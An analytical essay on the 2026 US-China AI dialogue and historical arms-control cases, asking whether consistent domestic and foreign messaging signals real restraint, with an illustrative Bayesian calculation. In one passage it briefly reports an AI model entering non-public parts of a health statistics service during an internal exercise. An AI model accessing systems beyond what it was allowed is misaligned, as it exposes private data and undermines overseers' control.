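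Voice of America did not find the agreement in any written statement released after the talks. The omission from China's account alone would be weak evidence, because Beijing evidently leaves other subjects out of its summaries too. In September the White House announced Chinese purchases of American coal and continuing work on rare earth supplies, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but China's list of eight outcomes mentioned neither.

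But China did publish the commitment on nuclear weapons in 2024. If Xi had accepted an equally specific commitment in Shenzhen, one might expect the Chinese text to include it. He probably agreed to a general principle of human control, which Bessent then described in more specific terms. But Xi may have agreed to exactly what Bessent said, and Beijing may not have wanted to bind its army in public.

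Even on Bessent's account, the agreement requires little restraint. The Pentagon has required human judgment over the use of force since 2012, and no government openly plans to let a machine start a major military operation. Bessent told CNBC that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". If he is right, neither country accepted a competitive disadvantage. In the same interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

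Beijing also softened its account of the meeting. Two days earlier, the foreign ministry had called the new chip rule economic coercion, but the English readout doesn't mention chips. In it, Xi asks only that the two sides "address each other's concerns" on trade. China's complaint about American restrictions had been a main point of its account of the 2024 Geneva talks. Beijing still objected to the restrictions, so the friendlier readout reflects the mood Xi wanted more than any change in China's position.

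### What the dialogue has produced

The two governments have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of incidents. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, they had published very little about how the talks or the warnings would work.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public documents did not explain who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would count, or what a government should do after receiving an alert. The article also mentions a possible test case from June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no sign that the model had reached individual patients' records. Washington might see no reason to tell Beijing about such an accident, while Beijing might think the channel exists for that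 purpose.

In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought cooperation might begin with sharing nonsensitive technical information, though distrust could slow even that.

The two governments also describe the dialogue's purpose differently. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that he expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and to discuss keeping human judgment "firmly in command". China's public summary listed neither subject and referred only to risks and benefits.

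Chinese officials have been reluctant to say more. On 28 September a reporter asked Guo whether China was changing its position, suggesting that the new mechanism followed the narrow American focus on safety and alerts. Guo replied that the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI and that China was willing to keep communicating with Washington, Sputnik reported. On 8 October a reporter asked Mao when the dialogue would first meet, and Mao referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to the financial site Wallstreetcn.

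That department may be the commerce ministry, which had announced on 24 September that the two countries had already held their first AI dialogue. If so, the officials who discuss AI safety also negotiate over tariffs, and probably over chips. Beijing could then offer cooperation on safety in exchange for looser export controls, and outside observers would find it hard to tell whether it made a concession out of concern about safety or to get a better deal.

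It isn't clear whether the session promised for November took place. EconoTimes found that the governments had not announced a separate date for it by 17 November. A week later, the Chinese magazine Caixin still described it only as scheduled for that month. The Shenzhen summit may have served as the session, since Bessent had said the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue.

The two militaries have a clearer record. Their working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). In September the militaries had agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. If Xi accepted what Bessent described, that memorandum would be a natural place to record it, because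 officers on both sides would then have to follow it.

In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri argues that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent wants to compare testing methods, so the subject may already be on the American agenda. A shared rule that a model must pass certain tests before release could delay some models in both countries, while comparing methods would not delay any. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

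## Whether consistency predicted restraint in earlier rivalries

It is too early to know whether the United States and China will keep the promises they have made about AI. The outcomes of older promises of restraint are known, so they offer a rough test of how well an observer could have predicted those outcomes by comparing domestic and international messages.

| Case | Home message | Foreign message | What the state then did |
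|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, 1963 (match) | The US will not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere | The same speech, reprinted in the Soviet press | Signed a partial test ban, but kept testing underground |
| Brezhnev, 1970s (gap) | The class struggle with capitalism continues | Peaceful coexistence | Broadly kept to limits on missiles, but armed allies in Africa and invaded Afghanistan |
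| Gorbachev, 1986–88 (match) | Nobody can win the arms race | The USSR will cut its forces by 500,000 | Began withdrawing troops and tanks on schedule |
| Xi, 2015 (gap) | China's new islands will partly serve military defence | China does not intend to militarise them | Installed guns, then missiles |
| Xi, 2020 (match) | Officials must plan for emissions to peak before 2030 | Emissions will peak before 2030 and reach net zero before 2060 | Built wind and solar power very quickly, but also approved many coal plants |

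### Kennedy and the test ban

In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, less than eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy announced talks in Moscow on banning nuclear tests. He also promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech quotes his pledge: "We will not be the first to resume."

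Kennedy gave American and Soviet audiences the same text in his "Strategy of Peace" speech, and some Americans disliked it. The *Columbus Dispatch* called it an "appeasement cue", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech*. Edward R. Murrow, who ran the US Information Agency, told Kennedy in *Memorandum From the Director of the United States Information Agency (Murrow)* that the Soviet newspaper *Izvestia* had published the speech in full.

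Kennedy kept his promise. On 25 July the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, and they signed the treaty on 5 August. But the treaty allowed underground tests, which both superpowers continued for decades. Washington could also check Soviet compliance from a distance, because atmospheric tests spread radioactive fallout. Kennedy could therefore have made this promise even if he trusted nothing Moscow said.

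It is hard to tell how much the speech helped Moscow judge Kennedy. Khrushchev told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that it was the greatest by any president since Roosevelt, but he said so the day after the negotiators had initialled the treaty. He had also agreed to the talks before Kennedy spoke. The *New York Times* considered that agreement the "big new fact" in the announcement, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Test-Ban Talks in Moscow Agreed*. Murrow noted that French newspapers attributed the speech to Kennedy's political troubles at home, so a home audience can give foreigners reason to doubt a promise as well as to believe it.

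Whether a leader's messages seem consistent also depends on which speeches an observer compares. Sixteen days after his conciliatory speech at American University, Kennedy told a crowd in West Berlin that anyone who thought the West could work with the Communists should come to Berlin. Khrushchev reportedly remarked that the two speeches seemed to come from two different presidents. An observer who compared them would have found them inconsistent and expected less restraint than Kennedy showed that summer.

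### Peaceful coexistence and class struggle

In May 1972 President Richard Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed a statement in Moscow that based relations between their countries on "peaceful coexistence". Each side promised not to seek advantages at the other's expense. This was the high point of détente, the easing of tension between the superpowers.

Brezhnev described the policy differently to his own party. In a speech that December for the fiftieth anniversary of the Soviet Union, he said that the class struggle between socialism and capitalism would continue in economics, politics and ideology, because the two systems had irreconcilable goals. He hoped to shift the struggle to forms that did not threaten war or an uncontrollable arms race.

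American analysts disagreed about which Soviet statements to believe. In 1976 the CIA invited outside experts, known as Team B and led by the historian Richard Pipes, to write an estimate of Soviet aims to compete with its own. Team B relied heavily on what Soviet leaders and officers wrote for one another, and concluded that Moscow was using détente to pursue military superiority. Supporters of détente thought that much of the talk of class struggle was a ritual Brezhnev's party expected of him, and that the arms treaties were a better guide to Soviet aims.

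Soviet behaviour gave each side some support. Moscow broadly kept to the limits on missiles that Brezhnev had signed, and Team B turned out to have exaggerated several Soviet weapons programmes. But Moscow also armed its allies in Angola and Ethiopia, and in 1979 it invaded Afghanistan. Brezhnev had given some warning of these actions at the party congress of February 1976. According to *Brezhnev in buoyant mood*, a press report on Papers Past, he called the Soviet Union a pillar of support for peoples fighting for independence and discussed Angola as an example.

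Brezhnev told both audiences that he wanted to avoid nuclear war, but he told his party more plainly how much rivalry he thought this still allowed. The gap therefore did not mean that he was lying to either of them. Americans who read the domestic speeches learned what his restraint did not cover. Those who took the speeches as proof that he rejected all restraint were wrong, because he did accept limits on missiles.

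Brezhnev made little effort to hide any of this, since Soviet newspapers printed his speeches and American officials read them in translation. The case is therefore poor evidence about governments that deceive foreigners, but it better supports comparing messages by subject, because a single verdict on whether Moscow favoured restraint would have been wrong about either missiles or Africa.

### Gorbachev's new thinking

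The Communist Party later dropped the doctrine that had separated the two messages. In its 1961 programme, the party had described peaceful coexistence as a specific form of class struggle. It removed the phrase from the new programme, which a party congress adopted in March 1986.

Mikhail Gorbachev, who had led the party for a year, went further in his report to the same congress. In the Russian text published by the Gorbachev Foundation (1986), he said security between the Soviet Union and the United States could only be mutual and it was no longer possible to win the arms race. He also called the United States the locomotive of militarism. The Los Angeles Times' *Highlights of Gorbachev Talk to 27th Congress* includes both an attack on militarism as "the most dangerous monster of the 20th Century" and an offer to agree on nuclear tests and medium-range missiles.

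Readers in Washington drew different conclusions. The CIA's *The New CPSU Program* (1986) noted that the party now expected "neither victors nor vanquished" in a nuclear war, whereas in 1961 it had promised that a world war would bury imperialism. But it found no hint that Moscow would pull back from its commitments abroad. The conservative Heritage Foundation's view was that Gorbachev and the congress had rejected change, as the title of its *Gorbachev and the 27th Soviet Party Congress Say Nyet to Change* (1986) shows.

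Party programmes were among the most authoritative Soviet texts, yet this one gave little idea of what Gorbachev would do. The CIA thought some of its inconsistencies came from passages added to please particular interest groups. A leader who sincerely wants restraint may still have to publish a vague text because colleagues who disagree help write it.

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the UN that he would reduce the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw tens of thousands of troops and thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe. He did not make this conditional on Western cuts. *Reagan, Gorbachev and Bush at Governor's Island* (Savranskaya and Blanton 2008) contains documents showing how he prepared the speech. A party conference had adopted the speech's main ideas as foreign policy guidelines that summer, so the principles reached the home audience first.

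Gorbachev's domestic and international messages differed in their details. When he told the Politburo on 3 November that he planned unilateral cuts, he left out the numbers. He also refused to publish Soviet military spending. If people learned that it was more than twice what the United States spent, he said, the new thinking would "go to hell". Gorbachev was sincere about reform, but an outside observer could easily have taken his hiding of military information from his own public as evidence of bad faith.

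Gorbachev's private plan involved more restraint than his public promise. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Politburo of the Central Committee* (1988), from three weeks after his UN speech, record that he planned to remove another 100,000 construction troops. He kept the public figure at 500,000 to avoid an argument with the West over whether such troops counted as soldiers.

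American intelligence did not foresee the speech. An estimate from November 1988 predicted that Moscow would prefer cuts on both sides and might try to pass off a reorganisation as a reduction. On the day of the speech Douglas MacEachin, who directed Soviet analysis at the CIA, told senators that a story about very large cuts was "totally unfounded", and news of the cut of 500,000 arrived during the same hearing. He admitted that if his office had predicted such a number a week earlier, people would have called it crazy. The party's new principles had correctly indicated the direction of Soviet policy, but analysts could not tell from them how far Gorbachev would go, or when.

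Gorbachev seems to have thought that words had achieved little. According to the minutes, he told the Politburo that critics had been dismissing the new thinking as talk because the Soviet Union had not withdrawn a single tank or cannon, and that announcing the cuts had undercut them. The Heritage Foundation's publications show a change of this kind. The foundation had seen no change in 1986, but in *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* it accepted that Gorbachev might want a genuine accommodation, though it thought he might equally be trying to divide the Western alliance.

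Some officials remained unconvinced. Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to the next president, George H. W. Bush, later described the speech as largely rhetorical. That suspicion was reasonable in December 1988, because a Soviet leader who only wanted the West to disarm could have given the same speech. The Los Angeles Times (1988) pointed out that the speech would probably affect Western defence budgets before the Soviet cuts took place. Italian officials complained to the American envoy Paul Nitze that they would struggle to maintain defence spending once voters felt safer (National Security Archive, 2018). For a few months, then, Gorbachev could expect to benefit from the promise before making the cuts.

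The Soviet military also tried to weaken the promise while it was being turned into orders. At the December meeting, the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, complained that the Defence Ministry wanted only "permissible" openness about the withdrawals. The ministry also proposed a "more defensive" posture for the remaining forces, although Gorbachev had promised the UN an unequivocally defensive structure. Foreigners could not read these drafts at the time, but would have learned more from them than from another speech.

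By October 1989 the National Intelligence Council (1989), which writes joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies, had concluded that the withdrawal was real. About halfway through the promised period, roughly half of the equipment and units had left Eastern Europe. The Council added that Moscow had not been entirely open about some of the consequences, such as the growth of artillery battalions in the remaining divisions from 18 guns to 24.

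American analysts still disagreed about Gorbachev's motives. In an estimate of April 1989, some argued that he wanted breathing space and that Moscow might return to its combative behaviour once the economy improved. Others saw a lasting change in how the Soviet Union defined its interests. Savranskaya and Blanton believe the Soviet documents prove the second group right. The documents do show that Gorbachev meant what he said in 1988. But the economy never recovered, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, so nobody found out how a richer and stronger Soviet government would have behaved.

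### Two promises by Xi

Standing beside President Barack Obama at the White House on 25 September 2015, Xi said that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands, reefs and islets in the South China Sea that several countries claim. China had been building artificial islands on seven of the reefs. That June, its foreign ministry had said that the construction was mainly for civilian purposes but would also meet military defence needs.

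By late 2016, satellite photographs showed anti-aircraft guns on the islands. China's defence ministry said on its Chinese microblog that the facilities were legitimate and defensive, and compared them to a slingshot that a householder keeps ready while someone swaggers outside the door. In 2018, American news media reported that China had placed anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on three of the islands.

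An observer who trusted the foreign ministry's earlier statement over Xi's summit remark would have predicted this correctly. But the ministry had made that statement to foreign journalists as well as to Chinese readers, so the contrast was more between Xi's reassurance in Washington and what his ministries routinely said than between foreign and domestic messaging. Chinese officials also argued that defensive weapons did not amount to militarisation and that American naval patrols did, and Xi's promise was vague enough to allow that interpretation.

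People also had reason to be suspicious without comparing texts. When Xi spoke, China had nearly finished a runway about three kilometres long on one of the reefs, and commercial satellites had photographed it.

Xi's climate pledge was more specific. On 22 September 2020 he told the UN General Assembly that China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak before 2030 and that the country would become carbon neutral before 2060. Domestic instructions followed within six weeks, when the party's Central Committee called for an action plan to reach the peak before 2030. The five-year plan of March 2021 included both goals, and that October the Central Committee and the State Council issued detailed guidance to officials.

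On the day of Xi's speech, his promise to foreign audiences had no visible domestic equivalent. Neither did Gorbachev's figure of 500,000 when he announced it. A promise made first to foreign audiences may therefore be sincere, and it is worth checking whether instructions to officials appear over the following year.

In China, these instructions led some local governments to restrict energy use so abruptly that in July 2021 the Politburo criticised "campaign-style" carbon reduction. Energy targets also contributed to power cuts at factories that autumn. This is fairly good evidence that telling officials to show restraint has drawbacks for a government, even if nobody would punish it for breaking its word.

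The power cuts also led Beijing to increase coal production and approve roughly 100 gigawatts of new coal power in 2022 and again in 2023. Over the same period, it built wind and solar power so quickly that it reached its 2030 capacity target in 2024. Its emissions were roughly flat in 2024 and 2025. China may well meet the first half of the pledge, but the deadline for the second half is more than 30 years away.

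The pledge is also a weak test of restraint, because much of what China did to keep it made the country more competitive. Chinese companies came to dominate the production of solar panels and batteries. A government that cared only about industrial strength and reducing oil imports might have made many of the same investments. Slowing the development of AI would bring fewer such benefits.

### What moved the White House over Berlin

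These cases show what governments did after making promises, but they provide less evidence about what made rivals believe those promises. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min 2018) studies belief directly, using the Berlin crisis of 1958–63. During the crisis, the Soviet Union repeatedly demanded that Western forces leave West Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany.

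The study used more than 18,000 declassified documents: diplomatic cables reporting what Soviet officials said in private, translations of Soviet public statements, and White House papers. Katagiri and Min first labelled about 1,900 passages by hand, according to whether each conveyed a Soviet willingness to use force over Berlin. They then used these passages to train a statistical model that labelled the rest. They also compiled a list of 91 hostile actions from *New York Times* reports. In most of these, Soviet or East German forces stopped military convoys, but the list also included the building of the Berlin Wall.

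Katagiri and Min then tested whether White House papers expressed more concern about Soviet resolve in weeks with more threats or hostile actions. Their April 2018 draft gives these estimates for statements by senior Soviet officials. The ranges come from models with and without controls for factors such as American elections.

| One additional hostile signal | Immediate rise in White House documents expressing concern | Long-run rise |
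|---|---|---|
| Action | 4.5–5.8% | 11.6–14.9% |
| Private statement | 2.1–3.3% | 5.4–8.4% |
| Public statement | 0.7–1.1% | 1.8–2.8% |

Actions mattered most, and private statements mattered more than public ones. Public statements had an effect so small that it could have been zero. This fits poorly with audience cost theory, which predicts that public threats are more believable than private ones.

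Katagiri and Min's explanation is that public statements are noisy. Governments make many of them, often for several audiences at once, and the Soviet ones varied more in how threatening they were. The draft gives an example from October 1973, when the United States put its forces on nuclear alert during a war in the Middle East. Many Soviet leaders concluded that Nixon wanted to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal. In Farrell and Gibbons's model, a second audience can make a speaker more honest, but in practice it can also give listeners a reason to think a message was meant for someone else.

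American officials sometimes paid attention to which audience heard a Soviet speech. A White House document from November 1961 noted that Khrushchev had stressed the horrors of nuclear war in August, which was unusual in a speech to his own people. The study counts this document as one in which a public statement conveyed Soviet resolve, but an analyst looking for restraint might have read the speech as a sign that Khrushchev was preparing his public to avoid a war. The study doesn't separate public statements for Soviet citizens from those for foreigners, so it can't show whether consistency between them made any difference.

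It also measures what the White House believed, not whether those beliefs were correct. Such beliefs can easily be wrong. In September 1962 the West German ambassador in Moscow, an experienced diplomat, had a long and friendly private conversation with Khrushchev. He came away convinced that Khrushchev would sign a separate peace treaty with East Germany soon after the American elections and so end the Western occupation of Berlin. Khrushchev never signed the treaty he had threatened.

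The study concerns threats, and private promises of restraint may work differently. A rival has some reason to prepare for a private threat even if the threat is probably a bluff, but it may lower its guard if it believes a false reassurance. Katagiri and Min also assume that if White House concern rose in the same week as private threats, the threats helped to cause it.

If their result carries over to AI, what Chinese officials tell Bessent in private will affect American policy more than anything in *People's Daily*. Outside observers can compare only public texts, and governments may give those texts little weight.

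### Few cases, chosen with hindsight

In these five cases, some restraint usually followed when messages at home and abroad matched, and less than foreigners had hoped for when they didn't. But five cases can't show how often matching messages predict restraint, especially when the person choosing the cases knows how they ended. People remember Kennedy's speech partly because a treaty followed eight weeks later. Promises that matched at home and abroad but came to nothing are easier to forget, and no one has counted them.

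The outcomes are also open to argument. Kennedy's case could count as a failure if the measure is the total number of nuclear tests, and détente could count as a success if it is only missiles. A fairer study would list every promise of restraint made in several rivalries and code the messages before checking the outcomes.

In most of these cases, visible actions would have persuaded an observer who had not read the messages. By the time of his UN speech, Gorbachev had signed a treaty with the United States that eliminated a whole class of missiles and allowed inspections. Within a year, Western intelligence could count the tanks leaving Eastern Europe. Satellites photographed Xi's runway. These cases therefore can't show how well matching messages predict restraint when there is little other evidence. AI is closer to that situation, because a company can train a model inside an ordinary-looking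 data centre.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and publicly supported the ban at home and abroad, but then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Deceiving its own officials on this scale should have put the government at serious risk of exposure, and Western agencies did become suspicious after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979. But they did not learn how large the programme was until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

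## How much a match or a gap should change an observer's estimate

The Soviet government's domestic and foreign messages about biological weapons matched, and both were false. A match therefore can't prove restraint, but it can raise an observer's estimate that the restraint is sincere. The size of the increase depends on how much more often messages match when a government intends restraint than when it doesn't.

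### The calculation

Suppose a rival has promised other governments that it will hold back on AI, and an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that it intends to keep the promise. The observer then reads what the rival has told its own officials and finds either a match or a gap. Suppose governments that intend restraint produce a match 60% of the time, compared with 30% for governments that don't intend it. These numbers are made up to show how the calculation works.

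Out of 100 governments in this position, the observer would expect the following:

| | Match | Gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intends restraint | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Does not | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

If the observer finds a match, the rival is one of 36 governments, of which 12 intend restraint, so the estimate rises to 33%. If the observer finds a gap, the rival is one of 64, of which 8 intend restraint, so the estimate falls to 12.5%.

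The likelihood ratio gives the same answer with less work. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. For a match it is 60/30, or 2. For a gap it is 40/70, or about 0.57. The observer multiplies the odds by it:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. A match changes the odds to 1 to 2, and a gap changes them to 1 to 7.

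Even after a match, the observer should think the rival probably doesn't intend restraint. The starting estimate matters a great deal. An official who first put the chance that the rival intended restraint at 5% would end just below 10%, while a colleague who started at 50% would end at 67%. The two could therefore recommend opposite policies even if they agreed completely on how much weight the match deserved.

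Nobody has measured how often either kind of government produces a match, so an observer should try several values. Each row below also starts from 20%.

| Situation | Match if it intends restraint | Match if it doesn't | Estimate after a match | Estimate after a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 60% | 30% | 33% | 12.5% |
| Leaders often hide their restraint at home | 35% | 30% | 23% | 19% |
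| Racing governments copy their foreign promises into home texts | 60% | 55% | 21% | 18% |
| Only binding instructions to officials count as a home message | 40% | 5% | 67% | 14% |

The comparison is hardly worth making in the second and third rows. A match in the last row is rarer but much more informative, because few governments that meant to race would issue such instructions.

### Leaders who hide their concessions

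A gap is a false alarm when a leader intends restraint but denies it at home. President Kennedy did this in the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey in return for removing Soviet missiles from Cuba. On the evening of 27 October, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the president was ready to agree. Robert Kennedy expected the withdrawal to take four or five months. But he said the president "can't say anything public in this regard about Turkey", according to Dobrynin's cable that night, published by the National Security Archive.

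Khrushchev tried to get the promise in writing. Dobrynin (1962), in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin*, reported that Robert Kennedy handed the letter back on 30 October and offered only his word, saying that such a document could do "irreparable harm to my political career".

At home, the president concealed the deal. The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) describes how he misled three former presidents about the missiles in Turkey. He also secretly edited a magazine article that portrayed Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the UN, as an appeaser for suggesting a trade. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later wrote, "We denied in every forum that there was any deal." Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, admitted in 1989 that he had cut the deal from Robert Kennedy's memoir before publication.

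The president kept the promise about a month late, when the last Jupiter in Turkey came down on 24 April 1963. This was a fairly modest act of restraint, because American submarines with newer missiles took over the Jupiters' role. Still, the departing American commander in Europe objected that the withdrawal would weaken the country's nuclear forces.

If a Soviet analyst had thought the promise 50% likely to be sincere and applied the likelihood ratio of 0.57 to the president's denials, the estimate would have fallen to 36%, even though the promise was sincere. But Khrushchev knew why the president was denying the deal, and wrote to him that he was right not to discuss it publicly. When a leader asks for secrecy in advance, the other side should expect a gap whether or not the promise is honest. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the gap should barely change the estimate, although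 a dishonest leader can also ask for secrecy.

The Kennedys were worried about allies as well as critics at home. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that announcing the withdrawal would tear NATO apart. *The Sound of Silence*, a study of negotiations over American military bases abroad, finds that governments often keep secrets mainly from third countries rather than their own public. A president who made a concession to Beijing on AI might deny it at home because allies would hear any admission.

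*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) explains more generally why a leader's words at home can be a poor guide to what the leader wants. In what Putnam calls a two-level game, a leader bargains both with foreign governments and with parties, agencies and interest groups at home. The leader's win-set is the set of agreements that the home side would accept. A small win-set makes a deal less likely, but it also helps the leader bargain, because the leader can say that any further concession would fail at home. A leader who wants restraint therefore has some reason not to win over the home audience too early.

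Putnam's main example is the 1978 Bonn economic summit. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed to stimulate his country's economy but acted reluctant in public to the end. In fact he favoured the policy, but his finance ministry, coalition partners and the central bank opposed it, so he "let himself be pushed" by foreigners. Germany carried out its part of the deal, though anyone who had judged Schmidt by what he told Germans would have expected him to evade it.

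A president who wanted limits on AI training could do the same by complaining about Chinese demands in public and then accepting them. In September 2026, Trump's administration was more cooperative in its talks with China than Trump was in his posts. This gap went in the same direction as Schmidt's, but the Americans had not offered a slowdown, so they had none to hide.

Private diplomacy can also make it easier for a government to back down. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) models a crisis in which both governments have a home audience. A private threat is less credible than a public one, but it can work just as well because the government that receives it can back down without its own public punishing it. If this holds for AI, leaders will tend to hide restraint that looks like surrender to a rival and announce restraint they can present as their own idea. A gap is therefore weaker evidence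 that a promise is insincere if the promise followed a rival's demand.

Putnam's argument also gives an observer a reason to value a match. A leader may make a sincere promise and then fail to get it accepted at home, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. In the 1960s, for example, American trade negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule, but Congress did not ratify the change. If half of the governments that intended restraint failed in this way, a rival with a 33% chance of intending restraint would have only a 17% chance of delivering it. A leader who has already argued for restraint at home has probably done some of the work of getting it accepted. A match may therefore be better evidence that a promise will be accepted at home than that the leader means it.

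### Matches that cost little

False reassurance is the opposite error, in which the observer finds a match but the government races anyway. A government can produce a match most simply by writing its domestic texts for foreign readers. The *Qiushi* essay contained nothing that would change how party members did their jobs, so a racing government could publish a text like it while giving up little.

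*Costly Concealment* (2022) argues that such deception is harder than it looks. A government that plans to exploit its rivals has to discuss the plan among many people and offices, and outsiders may find out. To prevent leaks, it must monitor its staff and restrict what they tell one another, which makes the policy less effective. If nothing hostile comes out, that is stronger evidence of good intentions when the government is more transparent.

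On this argument, a match is stronger evidence of restraint when it comes from a government that leaks than from a closed one. Suppose a government that intends restraint produces a match 60% of the time, whether it is open or closed. If an open government that means to race produces one only 15% of the time, a match raises the estimate that the government intends restraint from 20% to 50%. If a closed government that means to race produces one 45% of the time, the estimate rises only to 25%. American officials talk to reporters far more freely than Chinese officials do, so a promise of restraint that Washington repeated at home would deserve more weight than the same promise from Beijing.

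This argument may be weaker for AI, though, because private companies set much of the pace of development. A government could promise restraint to everyone and leave the companies alone, so it would have no orders contradicting its promise to hide.

A leader who fears AI but races because rivals might not stop can honestly tell every audience, "We will slow down if they do." That also produces a match, and the coding rules count the statement as support for restraint.

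In the first example, 24 of the 80 governments that did not intend restraint produced a match. Suppose 20 of the 80 had leaders who feared AI but would still race, and that these governments matched 60% of the time, while the other 60 matched 20% of the time. Each group would then produce 12 matches. If 60 of the 80 had such leaders instead, 40 would match, and a match would raise the estimate only from 20% to 23%. A match is therefore weaker evidence that a government will slow down alone when more leaders fear AI.

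An observer can deal with this by asking separately whether the rival will hold back whatever others do, and whether it would join an agreement that both sides could check. A rival that is racing out of fear is unlikely to hold back on its own but fairly likely to join such an agreement.

Vague wording makes a match even easier to achieve. Almost anyone could accept Xi's phrase "always under human control". Roytburg reports that the day before Xi used it at the White House, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio asked the UN Security Council for AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". If 95% of governments that intended restraint used such a phrase both at home and abroad, and 90% of the others did too, a match would raise the estimate from 20% to 21%. A government that left the phrase out at home or abroad would stand out more, and the estimate for it would fall to 11%.

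An analyst who searches enough domestic texts can also find a match when the government doesn't intend restraint. Suppose each domestic text from such a government has a 30% chance of matching its foreign promise, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of ten texts matches is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A government that intends restraint is almost certain to have a matching text too, so finding one should barely change the analyst's estimate.

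Large governments produce many texts that an analyst could search. Min, who worked on the study of the Berlin crisis, points out that while Trump was threatening North Korea on Twitter in 2017, his secretaries of defence and state were making more measured statements. An analyst could have matched North Korea policy to almost any foreign message by choosing the right speaker. If the analyst fixes the pairs of texts in advance, the 30% does not rise to 97%.

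### Matches that are harder to fake

Orders to officials are harder to fake than speeches because people act on them. In the Jupiter affair, Kennedy's words at home contradicted his promise to Khrushchev, but his administration's orders matched it. According to the National Security Archive, the Air Force had instructions to dismantle the missiles, although its leaders did not know about the deal. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, put a Pentagon lawyer in charge of the removal and told him not to ask why.

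The administration could hardly hide the removal of the missiles, though it could keep the reason secret. In March 1963 the State Department told its embassies in Turkey and Italy, which were both losing their Jupiters, to avoid any comparison with Cuba. It also advised them not to stop people photographing the trucks carrying missiles from the bases, since stopping them would only create more mystery. A Soviet analyst who compared the private promise with the orders, instead of with the speeches, would have found a match.

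For AI, the equivalent would be an order that a company or ministry could not obey while racing. It might cap the size of a training run, give an inspector the power to stop one, or cut the electricity available to new data centres. It should also cover the whole government, including the army. An observer who found such an order could reasonably use numbers like those in the last row of the table, though the Soviet biological weapons programme shows why the 5% should never be zero.

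A domestic message is also hard to fake if it specifies what its audience will lose, such as chip makers' sales or the generals' lead over a rival. A government that meant to race would alarm the people it needed and give its critics a quotation to use against it. A statement like "AI must benefit humanity" is easier to fake because it carries neither risk.

At Bonn, President Jimmy Carter promised to let American oil prices rise to world levels, which American drivers would notice. His political aides and many members of Congress objected. In April 1979 he decided to lift the controls gradually, so that prices would reach world levels by October 1981, some months later than he had promised. Putnam writes that people tolerate some differences between what leaders say at the domestic and international tables, but in the end "either energy prices rise or they don't." A training run is much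 easier to hide than the price of petrol, so a government that promises restraint on AI needs to state more of what it will give up in advance.

Neither Xi nor Trump appears to have told people at home what they would lose if their country slowed AI development. Since neither has promised foreigners a slowdown, this is not a gap between their domestic and international messaging. If one of them ever makes that promise, observers could check whether he also tells people at home what they would lose.

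Even domestic messages that require a sacrifice become less informative if rivals announce that they are looking for them. A government might set up an inspectorate, give it a small budget, and never let it stop anything. The observer would have to check whether the inspectorate had ever delayed a model that an important company wanted to release.

### How rivals misread the evidence

The calculation assumes that observers notice the relevant texts and weigh them consistently. Yarhi-Milo, in *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), found that leaders and intelligence agencies do neither very reliably. She attributes this to selective attention. Leaders trust their impressions from meetings and notice evidence that fits their expectations and their own theories of what reveals intentions. Intelligence agencies concentrate on weapons because weapons are what they measure best.

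Britain's judgements of Nazi Germany show what can happen when a leader trusts a foreign government's private assurances over its messages to its own people. In April 1934 Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, urged ministers to "listen to the Germans themselves". He had studied the speeches, broadcasts, books and school teaching directed at Germans, and by the middle of that year he had concluded that Hitler meant to change the borders of Eastern Europe. Neville Chamberlain, as prime minister, preferred his own impressions. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, he wrote that he had seen "a man who could be relied upon". Hitler had assured him that he did not want the rest of Czechoslovakia, but occupied much of it six months later.

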